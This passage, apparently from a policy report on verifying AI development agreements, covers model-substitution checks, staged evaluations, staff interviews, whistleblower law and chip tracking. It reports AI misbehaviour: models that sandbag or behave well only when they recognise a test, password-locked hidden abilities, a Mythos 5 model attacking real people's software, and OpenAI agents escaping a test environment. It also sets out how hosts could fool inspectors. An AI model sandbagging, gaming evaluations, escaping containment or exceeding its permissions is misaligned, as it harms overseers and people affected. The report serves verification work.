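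Cai and colleagues also note that a provider that recognizes a test question could defeat even a sensitive test by sending that question to the genuine model and using the substitute for everyone else. To counter this, the inspector could require the host to log every request, seed and answer, and to commit to the log before the inspector picks entries to re-run. The sampling formula for training segments applies here too, so a random sample of 299 answers would very probably include at least one from a substitute that wrote 1% of them. The host might leave some requests out of the log, but an inspector who also poses as a customer can check that the log includes the requests they sent. The log contains customers' private messages, so the re-runs should take place in the trusted data center.

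The inspector may not have the weights if the host refuses to let them leave its site. In that case, a secure chip can isolate the calculation and sign a statement of which software and weights it loaded. In a test by Cai and colleagues on one chip with a small model, this reduced the number of tokens processed per second by less than 3% under heavy load. The inspector then has to trust the chip's maker, which may be impossible if the host's state controls that maker.

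With a cryptographic proof, the inspector doesn't need to trust the hardware. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reports a trial on a model with 70 billion weights in which checking the proof took 46 seconds and required no access to the weights. Producing one answer and its proof took 13.9 hours. To save time, the system proved only five of the calculation's 163 parts. If the parts are chosen at random, this should catch a completely different model, but it has only a 3% chance of catching a false step confined to one part. The method might suit a few disputed answers, but not routine checks.

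Any inspection method has to allow for the different ways an honest host might run its model. In *CertClaim* (2026), the host first declares its permitted configurations, and the inspector rejects the host's claim only if none of them can explain the evidence. The procedure limits the chance of a false accusation to a chosen level, whichever permitted configuration the host uses. The list should be short, since each new entry gives a dishonest host another possible excuse.

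### What a host may want the tests to show

Even when the inspector has the right model, the host may have prepared it for the tests. If the questions have leaked, the host can train the model on them. Without knowing the questions, the host can still train the model to behave differently when it detects signs of a test. The host can also use special settings during the visit, such as a stricter hidden instruction or a tighter limit on how long the model may reason.

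A host may want a model to score high on safety tests, which measure how reliably it refuses harmful requests or follows its instructions, and low on tests of dangerous abilities, such as designing a weapon.

| Preparation | To raise a safety score | To lower a score for dangerous ability | Main check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on known questions | The model learns to refuse the requests on the test | The model learns wrong answers to the test questions | Fresh questions of the same kind |
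| Special settings for the visit | A filter or hidden instruction blocks bad answers | The model gets fewer tools or less time | The inspector runs the committed model and chooses the settings |
| Training to recognize tests | The model behaves well only when it detects a test | The model fails only when it detects a test | Realistic material; for hidden ability, further training by the inspector |

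The inspector should try to make the model misbehave on a safety test, using unusual wording, long tasks and repeated attempts. On a test of dangerous ability, the inspector should help the model succeed by giving it good tools, enough time and many attempts, because a model that solves a problem once in 20 tries may still be useful to someone building a weapon. An inspector who runs each test once under the host's settings is likely to get the result the host wants on both kinds of test.

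Deliberate underperformance is hard to detect from answers alone, whether the host or the model causes it, because an intentionally wrong answer looks the same as an honest mistake.

### Keeping the questions secret

The best protection against rehearsal is for the host to commit to the final checkpoint before the inspector writes or draws the questions, so that the host can't train that checkpoint on them. The inspector should then run the test on a trusted machine with no outside connection and take away the questions and answers. Otherwise the host's logs will contain a copy of the test, and the inspector can't safely reuse it. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) notes the broader problem that providers can game a measure whenever they can foresee how the evaluator will apply it.

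Writing a new test for every visit takes a lot of expert time. If an expert needs four hours to write and check one question, 200 questions take 800 hours. Questions about weapons are also sensitive, which limits who can write them. Running the test takes little compute. If the example model writes 20,000 tokens per question, 200 answers take about 4 × 10^18 FLOP, or three chip-hours at 40% utilization.

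An inspector can reduce the cost of each visit by drawing questions at random from a large pool. Suppose the pool has 5,000 questions, 500 of them have leaked, and each test uses 200. About 20 leaked questions will appear in the test. A model that would normally score 70% but answers every leaked question correctly would score about 73%. The host would need to obtain most of the pool to change the result much. If the host knew in advance which 200 questions would be used, it would need only those to produce a perfect score.

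Secrecy also disadvantages an honest host, because it can't challenge a faulty question it has never seen. The inspector could show the host a few randomly chosen questions after the test and then retire them. Experts whom both sides accept could review the other questions in advance, although each additional reviewer could leak them.

### Comparing known and fresh questions

If the host may have seen an old test, the inspector can use it to look for rehearsal. Suppose the model answers 90% of 200 known questions correctly, but only 70% of 200 fresh questions on the same subjects. The standard error, which measures how much the gap would typically vary by chance, is:

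√(0.9 × 0.1 / 200 + 0.7 × 0.3 / 200) ≈ 0.039

The gap of 0.20 is about five standard errors. If the model were equally good at both sets, a gap this large would occur by chance less than once in a million comparisons. With only 50 questions in each set, the same gap would be about 2.6 standard errors, which is suggestive but a weak basis for an accusation.

Ruling out chance doesn't establish that the host cheated. The fresh questions may be harder, less clearly worded, or about events that happened after the developer gathered its training data. Old questions often appear on public websites, where a developer collecting text for pre-training can pick them up by accident.

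A model with internet access might look up published answers to the old questions during the test. CAISI (2025), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, developed a way to look for such cheating. Several AI models read the record of what the tested model did, compare it with a list of known ways to cheat, and give each suspicion a confidence score from 1 to 10. The inspector can use such a tool to find suspicious answers and then read those records directly. Removing internet access would prevent the model from looking up answers, but the test might then understate what the model can do in normal use.

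The inspector can measure the difference in difficulty by giving both sets to a reference model that can't have trained on either. Suppose it scores 75% on the known questions and 70% on the fresh ones. Difficulty then probably accounts for five points of the original 20-point gap, leaving 15. But the reference scores add their own random error. If the four scores vary independently, the remaining gap has a standard error of about six points, so the gap is now about 2.5 standard errors, down from about five. More questions would reduce the standard error.

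Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) at the company Scale AI made a similar comparison using school arithmetic. They wrote more than 1,000 new problems to match a popular public test. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, while many leading models showed little difference. Neither result is strong evidence about intent, since developers could have included the public test in their training data without noticing.

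The training record can help settle that. The inspector can search the committed data for the old questions and close paraphrases. A few copies scattered through billions of web pages suggest an accident, but thousands of reworded versions in the last days of training would be hard to explain innocently. A host could keep such a stage out of the record, but then the tested weights would not match the recorded final checkpoint.

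For a test of dangerous ability, the inspector should look for a lower score on known questions than on fresh ones. A model that correctly answers 20% of the known questions and 60% of the fresh ones has probably learned to fail the known ones. Accidental exposure to correct answers can't explain this gap, because it would raise the score on known questions, but the gap could also appear if the known questions are harder.

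### What Volkswagen's road tests exposed

Fresh questions don't help if the host changes the conditions for the whole visit. Carmakers faced the same temptation in laboratory tests of exhaust emissions. In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University used portable instruments to measure emissions from diesel cars on ordinary roads. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides, and a Passat 5 to 20 times, although both models met the limit in the laboratory.

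Volkswagen first blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update. California's regulator kept testing and found that emissions were still too high. In September 2015, while regulators were refusing to approve its models for the next year, Volkswagen admitted that its software recognized the laboratory test. The software detected the test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves when a car is on rollers, and turned the emission controls fully on only during the test. Volkswagen had installed it in about 11 million cars worldwide.

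The researchers found the fraud by measuring the same cars in ordinary use. Better laboratory instruments wouldn't have found it, because the laboratory measurements were accurate. An AI inspector can similarly send test material to the public service from ordinary customer accounts and compare the answers with those from the committed model on a trusted machine. If the service and the model behave differently, the inspector can ask for the hidden instructions and filters that the host uses in each case.

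Customer accounts cost little, but the comparison has limits. The host may recognize a customer who asks 200 weapons questions in an afternoon, so the inspector should spread the questions over many accounts and mix them with ordinary requests. Public services also usually have filters that block dangerous questions, which would hide the model's ability to answer them. The host's own staff may use the model without those filters. To check that use, the inspector would need a sample of internal requests and answers, which is far more intrusive.

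### Further training to bring out hidden ability

In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) argue that testers who can only question a model and read its answers can't see everything it might do, because its behavior can vary with its surroundings. They propose giving outside evaluators controlled access to the model's weights and internal activity. With this access, an inspector can train a copy further and compare it with the original.

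To look for a hidden ability, the inspector trains the copy on correct solutions to problems like those in the test, then tries it on new problems. If the model already has the ability, it may start using it after a few examples. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) tried this on models they had trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. A few high-quality examples were often enough to recover the ability without the password.

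Training the example model on 1,000 solutions of 2,000 tokens each, repeated ten times, takes about 6 × 10^19 FLOP, or 42 chip-hours at 40% utilization. The inspector would still need at least 40 trusted chips with 150 gigabytes of memory each to hold the model and its optimizer state. Training only a small set of added weights would take less memory. Finding experts to write the solutions would probably cost more than the computing.

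The host might reasonably object that the inspector taught the model the ability instead of finding it. The inspector can respond by giving the same training to a comparable model that is known to lack the ability. If ten examples raise the host's model from 10% to 70% and the other model only from 10% to 15%, teaching is an unlikely explanation. If training fails to raise the host's model's score, that is weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability, because the inspector may have chosen poor examples or the host may have made the model resistant to this kind of training. The host will also want assurance that the altered copy can't leave the trusted data center and that the inspector will delete it.

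Further training is less useful for checking a high safety score. Almost any model will misbehave if someone trains it to, so misbehavior after training wouldn't show that the host had staged anything. The inspector learns more from how the unaltered model behaves in situations that resemble ordinary use.

### When the model recognizes the test

Creating those situations is getting harder. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests models before release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on December 2, warns that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. In one AISI test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it follows its intended goals. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report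 on the findings, gives the same figure.

A model that considers whether it is being tested doesn't necessarily change its behavior. Anthropic tried to measure this connection with tools that read a model's internal activity during simulated tasks. In 43% of the records for Mythos 5.2, reviewers linked awareness of being tested to a specific choice by the model, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company barely estimates how much this awareness changes the model's behavior, or in which direction. An inspector needs that estimate to know whether a good safety score is too high.

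This makes it hard to tell staging by the host from behavior of the model itself. Suppose a model refuses every harmful request during an inspection but helps with some of them in ordinary use. The host may have trained it to do this, as Volkswagen programmed its cars. Or the model may have learned to recognize tests from public writing about AI safety, or from training tasks that resembled tests and rewarded good behavior. The inspector would see the same pattern of answers in each case, and an honest host might be as surprised by it as the inspector.

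More realistic tests can reduce the problem. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had four models act as research assistants inside a simulated AI company to see whether they would sabotage safety research. With realistic material, the models did little better than chance at distinguishing the test from real use. Those models, which included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are much older than Mythos 5.2, so the same material might not fool a current model. The host could make the test more realistic by supplying real records of everyday work, but it would then know what the test looks like.

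The inspector can also measure the effect directly by running the same task twice, once with obvious signs of a test and once without. With access to the model's internal activity, the inspector can use techniques Tlaie and Farrell describe for strengthening or weakening particular patterns inside a model while it works. If the inspector can find the pattern that corresponds to being tested, weakening it should show whether the model's behavior changes. A host can't easily fake this comparison if the comparison runs on a trusted machine, but the inspector has to be sure the pattern is the right one.

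A host whose model behaves badly in a test can also argue that the model recognized the test and knew nothing was real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) give a reason to reject this argument in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, which examines an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 attacked real people's software during a security test. In simulated repeats, the model often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers recommend counting bad behavior as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

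The safety score is unreliable whether the host or ordinary training caused the behavior, so the cause matters little in deciding whether to release the model, but it is crucial to any accusation against the host. The inspector can search the training record for tasks that reward a model for recognizing tests, and can ask the engineers who chose those tasks what they were for.

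## Interviewing staff and protecting informants

Staging an inspection usually requires many people to tell consistent lies for months, which is harder than having one engineer lie about why a training task was included. Interviews also give inspectors evidence that doesn't come from the host's chips, meters or files. They can expose attempts to defeat the other checks, such as tampering with a meter so that it reads low, because whoever did the tampering knows about it.

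Baker and colleagues counted the people whom developers credited in their papers on three well-known models. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta listed 529 for Llama 3, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini. The companies defined "contributor" differently, and the counts leave out many people who might notice a violation, such as maintenance staff and suppliers' employees. On the other hand, a host could keep most contributors to a declared model from learning of a hidden run. Who would know depends on the violation:

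| Violation | People likely to know |
|---|---|
| False statements about a declared run | Engineers on that run; managers and officials who approved the deception; specialists who fooled the technical checks |
| Undeclared run on a known cluster | The engineers who carried it out; engineers who altered a lawful run to hide it; staff who manage the cluster; managers, officials and specialists as above |
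| Hidden cluster | All of these, plus builders, maintenance crews, guards, suppliers, and finance, purchasing and legal staff |

One academic told Baker and colleagues that the United States has only 100 to 200 hardware security researchers, including graduate students, and only a handful of groups that are very good at attacking hardware. An inspector could probably identify most of these researchers and give them a way to report that a host had asked for their help.

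### Choosing the people and the questions

The inspector should choose interviewees from records the host keeps for other purposes, not from a list the host prepares for the visit. Payroll, door and code records show who was involved, and the on-call schedule shows who had to respond when a run failed. Anyone who appears in these records but not on the host's staff list is an obvious person to interview. Since the host can edit its records, the inspector should also look at research publications and social media, and check whether the number of people in each role is normal.

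Choosing interviewees at random makes it hard for the host to know whom to coach. If 40 of 500 employees worked on an undeclared run, there is a 92% chance that 30 randomly chosen interviewees would include at least one of them. Baker and colleagues point out that if the host sends impostors or leaves people out of the group, someone in the group could report the deception.

Inspectors should interview each person alone, in a room where the host can't listen. In November 2002 the UN Security Council gave inspectors in Iraq the right to interview anyone in private, even abroad. But by late January 2003, all 11 people they had asked for private interviews in Baghdad had insisted on having an Iraqi official present. American search teams later found no stockpiles of banned weapons, so the refusals were poor evidence of hidden weapons. The 11 may have feared that their own government would suspect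 them of saying too much. Private interviews are safer for staff if everyone has to attend one.

A coached engineer will have an answer ready for "Which runs did you work on?" and "Did anyone break the rules?" The inspector learns more from questions about ordinary work that the engineer would not expect but could easily answer if the story were true:

- What broke most often during the run, and who fixed it?
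- Whose job was waiting for chips when yours finished?
- Who took over from you after the failure on Sunday night?
- Can you sketch the screen you used to watch the run?

The inspector then asks a colleague from the same shift the same questions and compares both sets of answers with the logs and meters. Suppose the on-call engineer says 10,000 chips stopped for three hours on Sunday night. The site's power should have fallen by about 10 MW at the draws assumed earlier, the repair log should have an entry, and the next checkpoint should be late. If the power didn't fall, either the engineer is wrong or something else was using the chips.

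Honest people forget dates and disagree about details, so the inspector should look for contradictions about things both interviewees would have noticed. The inspector should also let them check a calendar or their notes before treating a wrong date as suspicious.

### How well interviewers recognize lies

Interviewers should not rely on nervousness, eye contact or a confident manner to tell whether someone is lying. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined the results of experiments in which more than 24,000 people judged whether statements were true. On average, they classified 54% of statements correctly, when guessing would have given 50%. They recognized 47% of lies and 61% of truths.

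Suppose 10 of 100 interviewees are lying. An inspector with those success rates would suspect about 5 of the liars and 35 of the honest people. A suspect would have a 12% chance of being a liar, compared with 10% for someone picked at random, so the inspector's impression would be nearly worthless as evidence.

Unexpected questions can make liars easier to distinguish from truth-tellers. In *Outsmarting the Liars*, Vrij and colleagues (2009) separately interviewed the two members of each pair about a lunch that some pairs had eaten together and others had invented. The liars' answers agreed well on questions they could foresee, but less well when the interviewer asked about the layout of the restaurant or the order of events. By comparing the partners' answers, especially their drawings of the restaurant, the researchers could classify up to 80% of the pairs correctly.

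*Unanticipated questions can yield unanticipated outcomes in investigative interviews* describes a related experiment by Sooniste and colleagues. Some participants planned an innocent errand, and others planned a mock crime and prepared a cover story. Both groups described their intentions in similar detail, but truth-tellers gave more detail about how they had planned them. The liars had prepared a story without imagining the planning behind it. An engineer describing an invented training run might also struggle to explain why the team chose one setting over another.

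In *The detection of faked identity using unexpected questions and choice reaction times*, liars memorized a false identity, then answered 20 expected and 40 unexpected yes-or-no questions. Someone who had learned a false date of birth could repeat it easily but needed longer to work out the matching zodiac sign, which people normally know for their own birthday. A short delay would be weak evidence that an engineer was lying, because the engineer might be tired or working through an interpreter.

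Other experiments have been less encouraging. In *Detecting false intentions using unanticipated questions*, liars and truth-tellers gave equally plausible answers and did not differ significantly in how much they said about places or what they had perceived. *Unanticipated questions can yield unanticipated outcomes* found that interviewers who asked such questions were no better than chance at telling liars from truth-tellers, though people who read the transcripts afterward did better. An inspection team should probably have a second person compare the transcripts before anyone forms a view.

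Interviewers can also gain from waiting to reveal evidence. Hartwig, Granhag and colleagues (2006), in *Strategic Use of Evidence During Police Interviews*, had Swedish police trainees question students, some of whom had committed a staged theft. Trainees who had learned to hear the suspect's full account before revealing the evidence judged 85% of cases correctly, compared with 56% for other trainees. Guilty suspects who didn't know what evidence the interviewer had were more likely to contradict it.

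An inspector whose power readings suggest that supposedly idle chips were used for training could follow the same order. The inspector would ask the shift engineer to describe the night, then ask what those chips were doing, and only then show the readings. This works less well if the host knows what every meter recorded and can coach its staff to give matching answers. Evidence from outside the site, such as a foreign supplier's delivery records, is more likely to surprise the staff.

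The percentages from these experiments would probably not carry over to a real inspection. Most participants were students who had little time to prepare and little to lose. A host's staff may rehearse for months with help from people who know the research, and may face prison if they tell the truth. The 85% figure also comes from cases where the interviewer had relevant evidence from the start. Interviews seem best suited to finding claims that the inspector can check elsewhere.

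### Giving informants a safe routine

Some employees may want to tell the inspector about a violation but have no safe way to do it. Encrypted messages offer little protection to someone whose computer or apartment the host can watch. Baker and colleagues propose in-person visits to a building that the inspector secures, perhaps a small office near the host's own. The agreement would require the host to send relevant employees there regularly, for visits of equal length, so an informant would not stand out by going or by staying longer.

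At 30 minutes each, 500 employees would need 250 hours of interviews, or about seven working days with five rooms. That seems feasible a few times a year. Sending everyone to an interview would be impractical at the largest suppliers, such as the chip manufacturer TSMC, which has around 100,000 employees. Baker and colleagues would limit visits mainly to the most relevant staff, and let others use anonymous online channels if the host isn't watching them closely.

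The two sides would agree in advance on the questions and on what an informant may disclose. An employee could describe a suspected violation and tell the inspector where to look, but couldn't hand over weights, data or code outside a secure arrangement. The host could ask its employees afterward whether the inspector had pressed them for trade secrets. This would also give the host an excuse to question employees about their visits, so an agreement should limit those questions to the inspector's conduct.

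An employee can also help without knowing about any violation. The host would load its declaration onto a computer, and the employee would check the entries about their own work. A representative from each side would supervise but could not see the screen. The inspector would take only a fingerprint of the declaration, to confirm that the host had shown the same version elsewhere. For example, the declaration might show a group of racks serving customers when a technician knows that those racks were disconnected from the customer network in March. The technician could report the error without realizing that it concealed a training run.

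Baker and colleagues suggest encouraging reports with financial rewards, training and public support from leaders. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10–30% of the fines their information helps it collect, and awarded about $600 million in 2023. Rewards could attract false accusations, so the inspector would pay only after confirming a report independently. An informant who faces retaliation from a state may care more about asylum than money, and Baker and colleagues also propose offering asylum. The offer would have to include close family, whom the state could otherwise punish.

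Confirming a report can expose the informant. If an inspector hears about a hidden room on Tuesday and asks to see it on Wednesday, the host has a short list of suspects. The inspector could request several rooms at once or wait for a routine visit to that part of the building, but waiting gives the host more time to move the evidence.

### How many accomplices can keep a secret

The formula for sampling training segments also gives the chance that at least one accomplice discloses the deception, if each has the same chance p of disclosing it while it lasts and they all decide independently. With 200 accomplices and p = 1%, the result is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%.

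| Accomplices | p = 0.1% | p = 1% | p = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2% | 18% | 64% |
| 85 (GPT-4's core contributors) | 8% | 57% | 99% |
| 200 | 18% | 87% | more than 99.9% |
| 287 (all GPT-4 contributors) | 25% | 94% | more than 99.9% |

If each person who knows a secret has a 1% chance of revealing it, the secret would probably come out if 200 people knew it, but not if only 20 did. The 1% is an assumption, and nobody has measured the true figure for AI staff. A host can lower the figure by vetting accomplices, and if it falls to 0.1%, 200 accomplices are no more likely to reveal the secret than 20 unvetted ones.

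People in the same organization don't decide independently whether to disclose. They share a culture, see what happens to colleagues who speak up, and may face the same security service. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the host has failed to frighten its staff. If it has failed, each accomplice has a 5% chance of disclosing, and if it hasn't, nobody discloses. The average is still 1% per person, but the chance of at least one disclosure among 200 accomplices is 20%, compared with 87% if they decided independently, and adding more accomplices can't raise it above 20%.

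The Soviet biological weapons program shows how badly the simple formula can fail. The Soviet Union secretly expanded the program after signing the 1972 treaty that banned such weapons, and eventually employed tens of thousands of people in it. Western governments had suspicions but did not get a detailed account from a senior insider until 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the program's institutes, defected. With 10,000 independent accomplices, each with a 1% chance of revealing the secret, the odds of keeping it would have been about 1 in 10^44. But many employees knew only their own part of the work, and the security services watched them.

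Dividing the work in this way reduces the number of people who know that there is a violation, but employees still know about their own jobs. The declaration check is useful because each employee only has to notice that one entry is wrong. Interviews may still turn up nothing if the host divides the work well enough and everyone who would notice a false entry is loyal. Baker and colleagues say it is unclear whether incentives would overcome a major effort of that kind.

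### The dismissals at OpenAI

A dispute at OpenAI in 2026 shows how one event could affect many employees' willingness to talk. In July, OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another safety organization, examine internal records of the incident. Around the start of October, the company dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it.

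Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally that it fired him over how he communicated with METR, but gave no details, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni said the company accused him of talking too much to outside safety organizations, and he denied sharing its intellectual property. Wang said that OpenAI fired her for accessing an executive's email. In their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say that she had received the access for recruiting work, had asked the IT department to remove it, and had accidentally opened a sensitive message, which she reported within minutes.

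OpenAI says an investigation found that all three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told NPR that each had done so more than once and that the problem went beyond work with an outside evaluator. The company said publicly that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). A research leader wrote in an internal memo that OpenAI agreed with the letter's recommendations, which include keeping outside evaluators inside the company. Forlini (2026) notes in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the company has not disclosed its specific reasons. METR declined to comment.

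Outsiders can't settle this from the public evidence. A company may have good reasons to dismiss people who mishandle secrets and to keep the details private. The researchers have given a much more specific account, but they also have an interest in the outcome. Nobody has alleged that OpenAI was hiding a training run.

The effect on other employees matters to an inspector even if OpenAI's account is entirely correct. Korbak et al. write that former colleagues are now afraid to speak, and that internal policies for the investigation were still developing while they worked on it. If staff don't know which conversations could get them fired, they are safest saying little. An inspection agreement should therefore state in writing what employees may tell the inspector, and require the host to notify the inspector before dismissing anyone who has served as a contact. An outside panel could then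 review the host's evidence in confidence. Without such a review, every dismissal of a contact would look suspicious, and an honest host could not clear itself.

### What the law protects

In the United States, employees of AI companies who report a danger are unevenly protected. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch explain in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (2026) that there is no single federal whistleblower law. One federal statute protects reports of a "substantial and specific danger," but only by government employees. Private employees are generally protected for reporting particular kinds of wrongdoing, and most state laws, though not New York's, cover only violations of law. In September 2026, New York's attorney general invited AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices through a secure portal, anonymously if they wish (*New York urges AI workers to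 report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026)).

California's AI safety law, SB 53, protects reports of danger only when the risk is catastrophic, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. It also protects reports that a developer has violated SB 53. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility. The final text covers employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious safety incidents. A technician who noticed an undeclared run would probably have to rely on other laws.

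These gaps would matter in an inspection because an undeclared run might break an international agreement or a voluntary commitment without breaking any domestic law. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would partly solve this by protecting current and former employees who disclose violations of law or failures to respond to substantial dangers to public safety, public health or national security (Office of Senator Chris Coons' *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025)). But an undeclared run isn't always dangerous, so an agreement should require each country to outlaw false declarations and explicitly protect people who report them.

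In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill and extended them to contractors, who do much of the work in data centers. Sayidali and colleagues thought the amendment gave the proposal its best chance of reaching a vote. By mid-October, the full House and a Senate committee had passed their own versions of the defense bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). Senators were still contesting other parts of the bill on November 12 (Ioanes, 2026, *Democrats push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill*).

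The European Union's AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower rules to people who report breaches of the Act. Those rules also cover contractors and suppliers' staff, but they would not protect someone who reported a training run that broke only an international agreement.

Legal protection also comes late for many employees, who must first lose their jobs and then prove why they lost them. Companies can use money to keep them quiet before that. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. No domestic law will help an informant whose own government is behind the deception, so the agreement itself must include the private visits and the offer of asylum.

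### When AI agents replace accomplices

AI agents did a growing share of frontier research in 2026, which can reduce the number of people who must know about a hidden run. If each person has a 1% chance of disclosing the run, replacing a staff of 200 with 20 people who use agents lowers the chance of a disclosure from 87% to 18%. With five people, it is 5%. A host that needs only five accomplices can also choose the most loyal people and pay them extremely well.

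Baker and colleagues expect that, even if agents can do all the engineering, people will still be needed to lead, to build and maintain data centers, and to oversee the AI systems. Inspectors should therefore interview more electricians, repair technicians and guards as the number of engineers falls. These employees know which racks are hot, which ones they repaired last week and which rooms they can't enter, though they may not know what a chip is computing. Their knowledge is most useful for finding hidden or misdescribed hardware, but it won't reveal that a declared run used forbidden data.

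Baker and colleagues also raise the possibility of requiring developers to train AI engineers to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A host could leave out this training or remove its effects, but someone would have to decide to do so and carry it out, and that person could tell the inspector. The requirement might add only one or two accomplices. An AI engineer's report would also still need checking, since the AI could misunderstand a lawful job or the host could control what the AI sends.

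## Looking for computing outside the inspected site

A host can account honestly for every chip-hour at the inspected site and carry out a forbidden run somewhere else. The other site needn't be large. If each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second, as in the earlier examples, 10,000 chips complete a run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP in about 87 days:

3 × 10^25 / (10,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 7.5 million seconds

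The hidden site would draw about 14 MW, including cooling. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle as the largest AI data center operating in November 2026, with about 1,037 MW for its computing equipment, followed by Colossus 2 with 946 MW. The hidden site would need less than 1.5% of the power of either.

A larger run is harder to hide. A run of 10^27 FLOP would take the same chips almost eight years, while 100,000 chips would need about 290 days and 140 MW. But the computing needed to reach a given level of ability keeps falling. Scher and Thiergart cite 2024 estimates that each year better algorithms cut it about threefold and chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt. If both trends continued, a model that needs a 14 MW site to train today would need 3 MW in a year and 0.6 MW in two.

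### Following chips from factory to scrap

Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for buildings. Fewer than 20 factories can make high-end AI chips, whereas hundreds or thousands of data centers are big enough to matter, and many of those contain no AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point to stages of production that are even more concentrated. Only three companies make the fast memory these chips need, and only one makes the machines that print their finest circuits.

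*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes a registry in which every chip would have a unique identifier and states would tell an international body where each one is. Chips would be allowed only in factories, data centers, storage sites and places that destroy them, or in transit for a limited time.

Inspectors would test the registry by drawing chips from it at random and visiting the listed addresses. If a host has registered 200,000 chips and moved 10,000 of them to a hidden site, 5% of the entries are false, and 59 draws have a 95% chance of including at least one false entry. If the host has registered 2 million chips, 10,000 are 0.5% of the entries, and the inspectors need about 600 draws for the same chance. They also have to arrive before the host can truck a missing server back, and test the chip to confirm it isn't a replica.

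Chips might eventually report their own locations. Scher and Thiergart describe a method in which servers around the world send signals to a chip and time its replies. Light in optical fiber covers about 200 km per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within two milliseconds puts the chip no more than 200 km away. This could reveal that a chip has left the country, but not that it has moved across town. The method also relies on a secret key inside each chip. A host that extracted the key could send replies from one place while using the chip in another.

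A complete registry of chips would expose a missing cluster of any size, so a host would try to keep some chips off the registry. If a host with 500,000 chips falsely reported scrapping 2% of them, it would gain 10,000 unregistered chips, so inspectors should watch the chips being destroyed. A secret factory could also supply unregistered chips, although Koopmanschap and Barten think one could not currently make frontier AI chips.

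The larger gap is the chips that companies sold before any registry existed. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. They expect that further work could trace many of the others, but that about a million might remain untraced, enough for 100 sites like the one in the example.

### Estimates of smuggled chips

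Uncertainty about chip smuggling into China is another indication of how poorly outsiders know existing stocks. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought in the computing capacity of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips, roughly a third of China's total. The 90% interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100 is about as powerful as a chip in the example, so the gap between the ends of that interval would fill 130 hidden sites.

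The estimate combines two calculations. One starts with chips that prosecutors or journalists say went missing, which add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Nearly 90% of these come from two cases, Supermicro and a Singaporean cloud company called Megaspeed. Reporters found that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia had cataloged only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, leaving about 50,000 unaccounted for.

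Epoch AI reduces the total to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, then scales it up, assuming that about a quarter of smuggling is discovered. That fraction is a guess informed by research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. Epoch AI lets it range from 10% to 80%, though a note in the same report gives the upper limit as 60%.

The other calculation multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 dealers, each selling 204 to 12,000 chips a year, and adds an allowance for buyers who don't use dealers. The medians of the two calculations, 530,000 and 700,000, are fairly close, but both calculations depend heavily on press investigations. Epoch AI's method of averaging them produces a narrower interval than either has alone, so the true uncertainty may be wider.

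None of this shows that anyone has a hidden training cluster. The smugglers evaded American export officials, but the Chinese government may know where many of the chips are and could declare them under an agreement. Still, a foreign inspector who estimated China's stock from sales records would start with an error many times the size of the hidden site.

### Purchases and payments

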